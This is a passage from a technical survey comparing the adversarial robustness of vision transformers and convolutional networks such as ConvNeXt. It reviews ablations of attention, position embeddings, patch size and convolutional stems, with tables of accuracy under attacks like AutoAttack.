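The theory's conditions are far from those met in practice, however. It requires d to be much larger than the square of the number of training examples. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 values, while the square of the number of images in ImageNet's training set is more than a trillion. The synthetic experiments don't meet this condition either, so the pattern evidently holds somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers. But the advice to keep τ below ‖μ‖/log d_h is hard to apply to real photographs, because they have no single signal whose length can be compared with 4/255.

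*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* reports that the class attention maps of ViTs pick out meaningful parts of objects, and takes this as a sign that adversarially trained ViTs encode strong semantic information. Nearly uniform attention could not pick out those parts, so adversarial training at the usual radii does not seem to reduce real ViTs to linear models.

### Choices and the evidence for them

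Differences are in percentage points under AutoAttack unless the table says otherwise.

| Choice | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen augmentation gradually | from about 4% to 44% under PGD-5 (Bai and colleagues) | DeiT-S, ImageNet, random start |
| Increase the radius gradually | +0.7 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | XCiT-S12, ImageNet, random start, heavy augmentation |
| Use light augmentation | +9.4 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | XCiT-S12, ImageNet, random start, one attack step |
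| Raise weight decay to 0.5 | +3.0 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | XCiT-S12, ImageNet, random start, light augmentation |
| Raise weight decay to 0.5 | −6.8 for ViT-S, −20.0 for ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet, trained start, heavy augmentation, convolutional stems |
| Start from a standardly trained network | +7.3 for ViT-S, +4.5 for ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet, random crops, 50 epochs |
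| Use heavy augmentation | +0.1 for ViT-S, +4.9 for ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet, trained start, 50 epochs |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | +4.8 for ViT-S, +2.1 for ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet, trained start, heavy augmentation |
| Clip gradients | from 10% to 48.3% (Mo and colleagues) | ViT-B, CIFAR-10, trained start, SGD |
| Use SGD instead of AdamW | +2.3 on CIFAR-10, +0.2 on Imagenette (Mo and colleagues) | ViT-B, trained start, best schedule for each |
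| Mask attention gradients and patches early on | +1.0 on CIFAR-10, +5.8 on ImageNet (Mo and colleagues) | ViT-B, 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet |
| Drop the least-attended tokens | 35% less time, +1.4 under PGD-100 (Wu and colleagues) | ViT-B, ImageNet, 4/255, DeiT's usual recipe |

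## What attention, position information and other transformer parts contribute

Transformers and convolutional networks can be about equally robust after adversarial training, but some of their parts may still improve robustness while others reduce it. To measure what one part contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the network and its training fixed. The experiment that comes closest to this replaced attention with convolution, and robustness changed little.

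### Convolution in place of attention

Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has nearly the same layout as ViT-S but mixes its tokens with depthwise convolutions, which slide a separate small filter over each feature. Singh and colleagues gave both networks 300 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255, once with the usual patch stem and once with a convolutional stem. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at the training resolution of 224×224 pixels and at the resolution that suited each network best:

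| Stem | Token mixer | Clean | 224×224 | Best resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Attention | 69.22% | 44.04% | 44.2% |
| Patch | Convolution | 69.04% | 44.22% | 46.4% |
| Convolutional | Attention | 72.56% | 48.08% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional | Convolution | 70.02% | 45.90% | 48.1% |

With the patch stem, the two networks differ by nine images out of 5,000, so a network evidently doesn't need attention to reach this level of robustness.

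With the convolutional stem, ViT-S leads by 2.2 points in accuracy under attack. This lead is probably not due to chance, because ViT-S was also ahead by 0.9 to 2.5 points in the three shorter versions of the training recipe. But its lead in clean accuracy is just as large. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, both still classify about 66% correctly under attack. Attention seems to make better use of the convolutional stem for recognizing images in general, without making the recognized images harder to attack.

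Gaps of two points can also change with image resolution. At each network's best resolution, convolution leads by 2.2 points with the patch stem, and attention leads by only 1.2 points with the convolutional stem. ViT-S may be at a disadvantage in this comparison because its position embeddings have to be interpolated to fit a larger grid of patches.

Even swapping attention for depthwise convolution changes more than the token mixer. Attention holds about a third of the weights in a ViT block, while a depthwise convolution has very few, so the convolutional network needs 18 blocks instead of 12 to match the ViT's size. It also has no position embeddings or class token. One of these other differences could in principle cancel an effect of attention, but to hide a large effect it would have to cancel it almost exactly.

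### Pooling, attention and cross-covariance attention

Debenedetti and colleagues trained networks with three other token mixers on ImageNet, using their light recipe. The simplest is PoolFormer's average pooling, which has no learned weights and ignores what the tokens contain. The last column shows separate networks that the team trained and tested at an ℓ2 radius of 3:

| Network | Token mixer | Parameters | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
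|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | Average pooling | 22 million | 34.72% | 36.04% |
| DeiT-S | Attention | 22 million | 37.90% | 36.20% |
| XCiT-S12 | Cross-covariance attention and convolutions | 26 million | 41.78% | 39.94% |

Attention scores 3.2 points higher than pooling in ℓ∞ and about the same in ℓ2. However, PoolFormer had to be trained without the ℓ∞ recipe's higher weight decay, which had helped XCiT-S12, and it uses about 30% less computation per image than DeiT-S. The ℓ∞ gap is therefore weak evidence that attention improves robustness. Because pooling also smooths tokens, the gap is also weak evidence against the idea that attention protects a network by smoothing them.

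XCiT's mixer works quite differently. Ordinary attention compares tokens by computing QKᵀ, while cross-covariance attention transposes the product:

$$\mathrm{XCA}(Q,K,V) = V\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\hat{K}^{T}\hat{Q}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here each row of Q, K and V still belongs to one token, but K̂ᵀQ̂ compares features. Two features that are high in the same patches get a high score. The hats mean that each feature's values across the image are scaled to length 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1 before the layer divides it by τ, a learned temperature. The softmax turns the scores into a mixing matrix, which the layer applies to each token's features separately. With 384 features and a single head, this matrix would be 384×384 for any number of patches.

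XCiT computes its mixing matrix from the whole image, but no token directly receives the contents of another. Each block therefore includes two 3×3 depthwise convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring patches. XCiT also has a convolutional stem, fixed sinusoidal position encodings and a different treatment of the class token.

Because of these additions, XCiT's lead over DeiT-S cannot be attributed to cross-covariance attention. The convolutional stem alone could explain XCiT-S12's 3.9-point lead, since a similar stem improved ViT-S by 4.0 points in tests by Singh and colleagues. The ranking also depends on the training recipe, since the usual one with heavy augmentation exactly reverses it.

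Debenedetti and colleagues had chosen XCiT after a smaller test on 100 ImageNet classes. That test included CaiT, a transformer that keeps the class token out of the early blocks. The patches first exchange information among themselves, and the class token then collects it in two final blocks that leave the patches unchanged. CaiT also multiplies the output of each attention layer and MLP by learned factors, which makes deep networks easier to train. The attack was APGD-CE:

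| Network | Parameters | Clean | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 62.52% | 33.32% |
| CaiT-S12 | 25 million | 70.20% | 35.84% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 85.06% | 54.80% |
| XCiT-N12 | 3 million | 48.46% | 30.48% |

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that class attention helps and that cross-covariance attention helps even more. However, CaiT's gain is mostly in clean accuracy, and a slightly smaller share of its correct answers survives the attack (51%, compared with 53% for DeiT-S). XCiT-S12 led by 21 points in the 100-class comparison, but on the full dataset with the usual recipe it was four points behind DeiT-S. One difference is that the 100-class comparison used repeated augmentation, which shows the network three versions of every batch and amounts to training for three times as long. The 100-class comparison was a reasonable way to choose a network for further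 work, but it is weak evidence of which mixer is more robust.

### One change at a time in a tiny DeiT

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, tested more parts than any other study here. They started from DeiT-Ti, which has 5.7 million parameters, changed one part at a time and retrained the network on ImageNet. This isolates each part's effect well, but the networks had only standard training, and the attacks were weak. They used FGSM and PGD with five steps of half a grey level, and both could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, a quarter of the usual radius.

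| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| Convolutional stem | 73.6% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Tokens-to-token stem | 74.9% | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
| Depthwise convolution inside the MLP | 73.9% | 31.9% | 12.7% |
| Average of all tokens instead of a class token | 72.4% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

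Two changes had the largest effect under both attacks. One added a convolution to the MLP, so that the MLP also mixes information between neighbouring tokens. The other replaced the class token with the average of the patch tokens as the classifier's input, which doubled accuracy under PGD and barely changed clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it makes the result depend less on where an object is in the image.

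PGD accuracy rose from 4.3% with one attention head to 8.2% with eight, then slipped to 8.0% with twelve. The heads became narrower as their number grew, so the total number of features stayed the same. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, so part of the gain in PGD accuracy may come from a better classifier.

Two of the changes had opposite effects under FGSM and PGD. The tokens-to-token stem, taken from T2T-ViT, improved robustness under FGSM but reduced it under PGD, while local attention reduced it under FGSM and improved it under PGD. Mao and colleagues conclude from the FGSM result that restricting attention to local windows harms robustness, which is also how Shao and colleagues explained Swin's poor results. But Mao and colleagues' own results under PGD, the stronger attack, contradict this conclusion.

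Even the PGD results may mostly measure how hard the networks are to attack in five steps. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a DeiT-Ti with perturbations of up to about three quarters of a grey level, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A thorough attack at a full grey level would probably have left too little accuracy to compare the networks.

Mao and colleagues combined the changes they considered helpful into a new network, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). The smallest version, RVT-Ti, has a convolutional stem, more attention heads, convolutions in the MLP, no class token and a grid of tokens that shrinks towards the end. It reached 78.4% clean accuracy and 34.8% under FGSM. The team reports that the benefits of the changes add up, but this did not hold under PGD. There, RVT-Ti's accuracy was 11.7%, slightly lower than that of DeiT-Ti with the MLP convolution as its only change, even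 though RVT-Ti has about three million more parameters than DeiT-Ti.

### One token as a switch

The class token can also affect robustness when the classifier doesn't read it. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ViT-B/16 on ordinary and adversarial images at once, with two class tokens. The loss was

$$\alpha L(f(x;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{clean}}),y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x+\delta;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{adv}}),y)$$

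where ψ stands for the shared weights and each φ for one class token of 768 numbers. The classifier averaged the other tokens, so the class token could influence the answer only through attention.

The network reached 83.56% accuracy on ordinary images with the clean token, 0.92 percentage points higher than after standard training. It kept 49.87% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255 when using the adversarial token, close to the result of ordinary adversarial training. A network that shared all its weights between clean and adversarial images was not robust. Blending the two tokens gave intermediate trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy without further training.

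Changing only 768 of the model's 86 million parameters makes this difference. But the token selects a way of processing the image that the shared weights had to learn through adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that class tokens make networks robust. The switch is also not specific to transformers, since Rebuffi and colleagues obtained a similar one in both ResNet-50 and the ViT by duplicating the scales and offsets of the normalization layers.

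### Position embeddings

Mao and colleagues also trained DeiT-Ti with four kinds of position information and with none, and attacked the networks in the same way:

| Position information | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| Learned vector for each place | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| Fixed sine and cosine pattern | 72.0% | 21.9% | 5.9% |
| Learned from relative positions | 71.8% | 22.3% | 6.1% |
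| Computed from the image itself | 72.4% | 21.5% | 5.3% |

Removing position information clearly reduces robustness, and by more than one would expect from the loss of clean accuracy. The choice among the four kinds of position information matters much less. The kind computed from the image did worst under both attacks, perhaps because an attacker who changes the image can also change the position information.

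Mao and colleagues proposed replacing position embeddings with a learned factor for each pair of positions, which multiplies that pair's attention score. A factor near zero suppresses attention between the two positions whatever the image contains. In RVT-Ti, this method improved FGSM accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points over ordinary position embeddings in the same blocks.

Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern on 100 ImageNet classes without adversarial attacks. The tests used blurred and heavily compressed images and measured fragility as the share of clean accuracy that a network lost. Networks with learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings (which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position) were about equally fragile. A network without position information was more fragile, as was one that had position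 embeddings but received its patches in a new random order at every training step. Robustness seems to depend on a fixed link between an embedding and a place in the image.

The same measure, applied to the FGSM results of Mao and colleagues, is 0.77 without position information and 0.69 to 0.70 with it. This agrees with Mannes's results, but Mannes tested no adversarial examples. Naseer and colleagues also compared ViTs with and without position encodings, but they tested them on images with shuffled patches, where the ViTs without encodings did better. The adversarial evidence on position embeddings therefore comes from one tiny network with standard training, and none of these studies compared different encodings after adversarial training.

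### Patch size

The evidence on patch size is just as thin. Shao and colleagues tested two public ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimization, one with 16×16-pixel patches and the other with 32×32-pixel patches, which give 196 and 49 tokens. The results under AutoAttack were:

| Patch size | Clean | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
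| 32×32 | 63.8% | 48.9% | 23.6% | 9.7% | 0.8% |

At the smallest perturbation radius, networks with small patches are more accurate than those with larger patches by about the same margin as on clean images. At a radius of 0.005, the networks with larger patches are ahead by 1.3 points, but with 1,000 test images, a gap that small could be chance. Larger patches may make a network slightly harder to attack while making it a much worse classifier.

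Mao and colleagues found similar evidence when they moved some of DeiT-Ti's 12 blocks to finer grids of tokens. With two blocks on a 56×56 grid, two on 28×28, six on 14×14 and two on 7×7, clean accuracy rose to 76.4%, but PGD accuracy fell from 6.2% to 1.9%. Without the two blocks on the finest grid, PGD accuracy was 4.5%. This result may hold only for standard training, because networks with fine early grids, such as ConvNeXt, do very well after adversarial training.

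### Mixing tokens without attention

In tests by Benz and colleagues, MLP-Mixer, whose mixing weights are the same for every image, resisted very small perturbations about as well as ViT-B/16. When both were trained on ImageNet alone, the large Mixer did better than ViT-L/16. Each of these larger models misclassified about 20% of the images without an attack. PGD at 0.3 of a grey level raised the error rate to 67.3% for the Mixer and 77.0% for the ViT, although the two public checkpoints may have been trained differently.

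The Mixers did far worse against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. Benz and colleagues made such patterns on eight networks, with changes of up to 10 grey levels, and each pattern fooled both Mixers on at least 95% of images. The pattern made on ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 95.4% of images and ViT-B/16 on 12.2%, hardly more than the 9.3% that this ViT misclassified without it.

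Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation for this result, which is hard to reconcile with their other transfer tests. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 for each image separately, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, fooled Mixer-B/16 only 28.4% of the time. A single pattern that must work on all images should not do so much better with a smaller limit on the changes. The success rate against the Mixers is also nearly the same for every source network. An error in preparing the Mixers' input could cause this, so the finding needs an independent check.

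*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* reports that ResNets and MLP-Mixer consistently withstood attacks on a few tokens better than transformers did, which agrees with the patch tests by Gu and colleagues. The Mixer's mixing weights are fixed, so an altered token cannot increase its own weight as it can with attention, though it can still contribute extreme values. All these Mixers had standard training, so it is unknown whether they would be as robust as transformers after adversarial training.

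## From ResNet to ConvNeXt in robust training

A ViT adversarially trained with convolution in place of attention is about as robust as one with attention. The opposite experiment starts from a ResNet and adds a transformer's features other than attention, one step at a time. Croce and Hein did this in 2022 and raised robust accuracy by almost ten points. Most of the gain came from combining three changes that each had little effect alone.

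### What turns a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, designed ConvNeXt to test how much of the transformers' success on ordinary images depended on attention. They first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to DeiT's, which alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then kept the recipe fixed, moved the network towards Swin's design and retrained it after each change. The accuracies are averages over three training runs, without any attack:

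| Change | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage ratio | 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks | 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks | 79.4% |
| Patch stem | overlapping 7×7 filters, then max pooling | disjoint 4×4 squares | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolution, greater width | each filter reads all channels, 64 channels | one filter per channel, 96 channels | 80.5% |
| Inverted bottleneck | block is narrow in the middle | block is wide in the middle | 80.6% |
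| Larger filters, earlier in the block | 3×3 | 7×7 | 80.6% |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU | 80.6% |
| Fewer activations | three per block | one per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalizations | three per block | one per block | 81.4% |
| Type of normalization | BatchNorm | LayerNorm | 81.5% |
| Separate downsampling | inside the first block of a stage | in its own layer between stages | 82.0% |

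Channels are the numbers that a network stores at each position. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 channels has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, because each filter takes every channel as input. A depthwise convolution applies each filter to a single channel, so it has only 9 × 64 = 576 weights. This reduction let Liu and colleagues widen the network. Like attention, depthwise convolution only passes information between positions, and other layers mix the channels.

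A ResNet block reduces 256 channels to 64, applies a 3×3 convolution and expands the result back to 256. A ConvNeXt block applies a depthwise convolution to 96 channels, then expands them to 384 and reduces them back to 96, much like the MLP in a transformer. Applying the depthwise convolution first, while there are fewer channels, keeps the computation for 7×7 filters manageable.

BatchNorm rescales each channel using statistics from a whole batch of images, while LayerNorm uses only the values at one position. Separate downsampling layers at first made training diverge, so Liu and colleagues added normalization wherever the resolution changes.

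ConvNeXt also uses Layer Scale, a technique from CaiT that multiplies the output of each layer by learned factors. In ConvNeXt these factors start at one millionth, so each block initially passes on its input almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues list Layer Scale among their training settings but do not measure its effect.

ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50, and its standard accuracy is slightly higher than Swin-T's (82.0% vs. 81.3%). The patch stem and GELU barely affected standard accuracy, but they matter a great deal in adversarial training.

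### Two changes that work together

Croce and Hein repeated the process with adversarial training. They gave each version of the network standard training, followed by 16 epochs of adversarial training with a single FGSM step at 4/255. They then attacked 1,000 images with the APGD attacks from AutoAttack. Such short training produces lower accuracies than a full run, but it allowed them to compare 15 networks. These are the results for the main changes to ResNet-50:

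| Network | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% |
| New stage ratio | 62.0% | 27.5% |
| GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% |
| Depthwise convolution, greater width | 63.0% | 28.5% |
| Patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% |
| Patch stem and depthwise convolution | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 64.6% | 35.0% |

GELU alone adds 1.5 points and the patch stem alone costs 0.7. If the effects simply added up, the two together would gain 0.8 points. They actually gain 5.3, so the interaction between them is worth

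$$(33.4-28.1)-\left[(29.6-28.1)+(27.4-28.1)\right] = 5.3-0.8 = 4.5$$

percentage points. Another pair of networks in the table shows the same pattern. When the network already has a patch stem and depthwise convolutions, GELU raises robust accuracy from 29.1% to 35.0%, a gain of 5.9 points. That is almost the same as the 6.0 points it adds to the patch stem alone.

Better accuracy on unattacked images explains only part of the gain. Of the images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 46% correctly under attack. The share is 52% with a patch stem and GELU, and 58% for the complete ConvNeXt-T.

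Croce and Hein do not explain the interaction, but it may arise because both changes make the network smoother. ResNet's stem contains max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so its gradient jumps when a different value becomes the largest. The patch stem removes this source of jumps, and GELU removes the jumps caused by ReLU. Removing only one source might not help much.

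Croce and Hein's ablation found only a small separate effect from GELU, but Bai and colleagues gained nine points by giving ResNet-50 GELU while keeping its max pooling. Bai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with SGD, whereas the ablation used AdamW for 16 epochs. The small effect of GELU and the size of the interaction may therefore be specific to the short runs.

### Which steps exceed the sampling error

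A test on 1,000 images measures accuracy only approximately. If a network withstands the attack on a share p of all images, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.33\times 0.67}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two networks, the error would be about 2.1 points if each had its own test images. It is smaller here because all the networks faced the same images. If two networks had different outcomes on 15% of them, for example, the error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. These figures leave out the variation between training runs, which Croce and Hein do not report.

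By the rough standard of 1.5 points, none of the four changes clearly affects ResNet-50 when made alone, though GELU is borderline. Adding GELU to a model that already has the patch stem gains 6.0 points, and adding the patch stem to one that already has GELU gains 3.8. Adding depthwise convolutions to a model with both gains 1.6 points, just over the standard.

Croce and Hein then added the remaining changes one after another:

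| Step | Clean | Robust | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 64.6% | 35.0% | |
| New stage ratio | 66.3% | 35.5% | +0.5 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 66.0% | 33.3% | −2.2 |
| Fewer activations and normalizations | 64.6% | 31.5% | −1.8 |
| LayerNorm | 62.6% | 34.0% | +2.5 |
| Separate downsampling | 64.1% | 34.4% | +0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 65.2% | 36.5% | +2.1 |
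| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | +1.4 |

The larger filters have no separate row in the table, so their effect is probably included in the 2.1-point gain just before Layer Scale. Adding Layer Scale produced a gain slightly below the 1.5-point standard and made the network less robust to ℓ2 attacks.

The inverted bottleneck and the removal of activations and normalizations together lowered robust accuracy by four points, although both had slightly improved standard accuracy for Liu and colleagues. The short standard training may partly explain this drop. The network with the inverted bottleneck started adversarial training with 71.0% clean accuracy, compared with 73.9% for the one before it. But the starting point cannot fully explain the drop, because ConvNeXt-T started at only 71.8% and became the most robust network.

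The effect of one change can depend on the others, so these figures hold only for this order of steps. The inverted bottleneck might cause no drop in a network that already has LayerNorm and Layer Scale. The safest conclusion is that the patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions together account for 6.9 points of the 9.8-point gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T.

### Longer training and catastrophic overfitting

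Croce and Hein also trained three of the networks for 100 epochs, again starting from standardly trained weights and with only light augmentation. "Modified ResNet-50" is the version with a patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions. They tested public models from other teams on the same 1,000 images:

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Croce and Hein | 68.9% | 36.7% |
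| Modified ResNet-50 | Croce and Hein | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Croce and Hein | 70.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Bai and colleagues | 68.2% | 36.7% |
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues | 66.4% | 35.6% |
| XCiT-S12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 72.8% | 41.7% |

The modified ResNet-50's robust accuracy is 7.3 points higher than that of a ResNet-50 that already has GELU, a difference far larger than the sampling error. The remaining steps to ConvNeXt-T add another 2.2 points, though this gain is less certain. The two AutoAttack attacks that Croce and Hein left out did not lower any of these accuracies.

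When trained with single-step FGSM starting from the unchanged image, two of the three networks, the modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, suffered catastrophic overfitting and withstood only one-step attacks. This failure can set in very quickly. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes networks that become more robust over the first epochs and then lose all their robustness within a few iterations. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a case in which, around epoch 13, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under ten-step PGD.

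Wong and colleagues found that checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping when it drops can partly rescue such runs. Croce and Hein chose the final version of each network by its accuracy under FGSM, which would have favoured an overfitted network. They prevented the problem by using more attack steps, up to two for ConvNeXt-T and up to three for the modified ResNet-50.

The extra steps probably do not explain the gains. Croce and Hein also trained ResNet-50 with two steps, and it was no more robust than the one-step version from Bai and colleagues. The modified ResNet-50 may have been trained with three steps, but Singh and colleagues found that a third step added only 0.7 points for a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem.

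The 16-epoch ablation also used FGSM starting from the unchanged image, yet none of its networks collapsed. Wong and colleagues list the number of epochs among the choices that can make collapse more likely, so the shorter training may have helped. Milder overfitting could still have lowered some of the ablation's figures.

### ConvNeXt under the light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 110 epochs with the usual recipe, and training collapsed. The network's accuracy was 0.08% both with and without an attack, slightly below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network can still classify FGSM examples. Gradually increasing the perturbation radius did not prevent the collapse. In standard training, the same recipe brought ConvNeXt-T to 79.87% accuracy.

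With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 71.64% clean accuracy and 44.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured a similar 46.2% on a smaller sample, although they used different starting weights, weight decay and numbers of attack steps. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained and tested ConvNeXt-T at an ℓ2 radius of 3, it reached 41.44% accuracy, compared with 39.94% for XCiT-S12.

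### Whether transformers as such are more robust

These results remove much of the support for the claim that transformers are inherently more robust. The choice of convolutional network can matter more than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, ViT-S/16 is 4.30 points more robust than ResNet-50. In Croce and Hein's longer runs, ResNet-50 gained more than that from changes to its stem and type of convolution, without any attention.

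Their own comparison with transformers is less fair, because DeiT-S and XCiT-S12 started adversarial training from random weights. The light recipe gives a fairer comparison, because all three networks had the same starting point, training length and attack. With that recipe, ConvNeXt-T leads XCiT-S12 by 2.7 points and DeiT-S by 6.5. Debenedetti and colleagues tuned the recipe on an XCiT, so if anything it should have favoured the transformers.

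ConvNeXt is robust partly because it copies transformers. Liu and colleagues took its patch stem, GELU and LayerNorm from transformer designs, though they point out that researchers had already tried each of these changes in convolutional networks. If convolutional networks gain robustness by copying everything except attention, then the gain does not come from attention.

The result also seems to extend beyond training on ImageNet. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, including ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins, after adversarial fine-tuning on six datasets with little training data. It tests them on clean images, common corruptions and attacks in three norms. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. This ranking also reflects differences in pretraining, so it is weaker evidence about architecture than the step-by-step comparison.

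## Convolutional stems, and transformers against ConvNeXt on ImageNet

ConvNeXt's patch stem comes from transformers, and in Croce and Hein's ablation that stem made a ResNet-50 more robust when combined with GELU. Singh and colleagues then replaced the patch stem with a few small convolutions in both ViTs and ConvNeXts, and robust accuracy rose again. The small ViT gained four points, which brought it within a point and a half of a ConvNeXt of similar size.

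### Two ways to turn pixels into features

A ViT's patch stem is a single convolution whose filters cover 16×16 pixels and move 16 pixels at a time (a stride of 16). The patches therefore don't overlap, and a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid in one step. The convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues gave their ViTs reaches the same grid in four steps. Each step is a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2, which halves the grid's width and height, followed by normalization and a GELU. In ViT-S, the four layers produce 48, 96, 192 and 384 numbers per position. ConvNeXt-T's patch stem uses 4×4 patches, so two such convolutions can replace it.

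| Network and stem | Width of the grid after each layer | Pixels that affect one output |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patch | 14 | 16×16 |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 112, 56, 28, 14 | 31×31 |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 56 | 4×4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 112, 56 | 7×7 |

Neighbouring tokens in a ViT are 16 pixels apart. The regions they draw on overlap by 15 pixels with the convolutional stem and do not overlap with the patch stem. The convolutional stem adds 8.1% to the computation of ViT-S, 2.0% to that of ViT-B and 2.9% to that of ConvNeXt-T.

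### Early convolutions in standard training

The idea came from Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, who suspected that the patch stem makes ViTs hard to train. They replaced it with a short stack of convolutions and removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal. They also tried stems that apply three convolutions and then cut the resulting features into disjoint squares. These are the accuracies of a network about the size of ViT-S after 50 epochs of standard training, without any attack:

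| Stem | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, 16×16 | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Three convolutions, then 16×16 squares | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Three convolutions, then 8×8 squares | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| Three convolutions, then 4×4 squares | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Three convolutions, then 2×2 squares | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Overlapping convolutions only | 76.0% | 75.3% |

Smaller square patches give higher accuracy and make the choice of optimizer matter less. The convolutional stem also made training less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay, which Xiao and colleagues tested by training 64 copies of each network with random values of both. With SGD and a convolutional stem, about 60% of the ViT-B-sized networks came within four points of the best result. With a patch stem, fewer than 20% did, and most runs failed to converge.

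It is still unclear why this works. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that the patch stem's large filters and long strides make it hard to optimize. They cite earlier work on self-supervised ViTs, where freezing the patch stem at its random initial weights made training more stable. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) instead credits the convolutional stem's "scaled ReLU" structure, which it says stabilizes training and makes the tokens more diverse. But when Xiao and colleagues added batch normalization and a ReLU to the ordinary patch stem, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. If the activation function matters, it seems to need the small convolutions as well.

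### The gain in robust accuracy

Adversarial training is harder than standard training, so Singh and colleagues tested whether a convolutional stem would help there too. They compared the stems at each stage of their training recipe, with two attack steps at 4/255. The table shows how many points the convolutional stem added under AutoAttack:

| Adversarial training | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
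| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| Start from a standardly trained network | +5.2 | +0.6 |
| Heavy augmentation as well | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | +4.0 | +0.9 |

With 300 epochs of training, the convolutional stem raised ViT-S from 44.04% to 48.08% and ConvNeXt-T from 48.60% to 49.46%. In larger networks, trained for 50 epochs, it added 1.6 points to ViT-M and 2.6 to ViT-B, but at most 0.1 to ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B. The isotropic ConvNeXt, which has 16×16 patches but no attention, gained 1.7 to 3.6 points. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how coarse the original patches are, rather than on attention.

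InternImage, a convolutional network whose filters can shift their sampling points, fits this pattern. Its original design has a convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues replaced that stem with ConvNeXt's patch stem and trained both versions for 50 epochs, and both reached 47.0% robust accuracy.

About half of ViT-S's gain in robust accuracy comes from its higher clean accuracy, which rose from 69.22% to 72.56%. If attacks had still fooled the same share of correctly classified images, robust accuracy would have risen to only 46.2%.

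The networks with convolutional stems had also received extra standard training, because they had no public weights. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because they started adversarial training with slightly lower clean accuracy than the public networks. Extra computation is not a convincing explanation either, since ViT-B gained 2.6 points from a stem that added only 2% to its computation.

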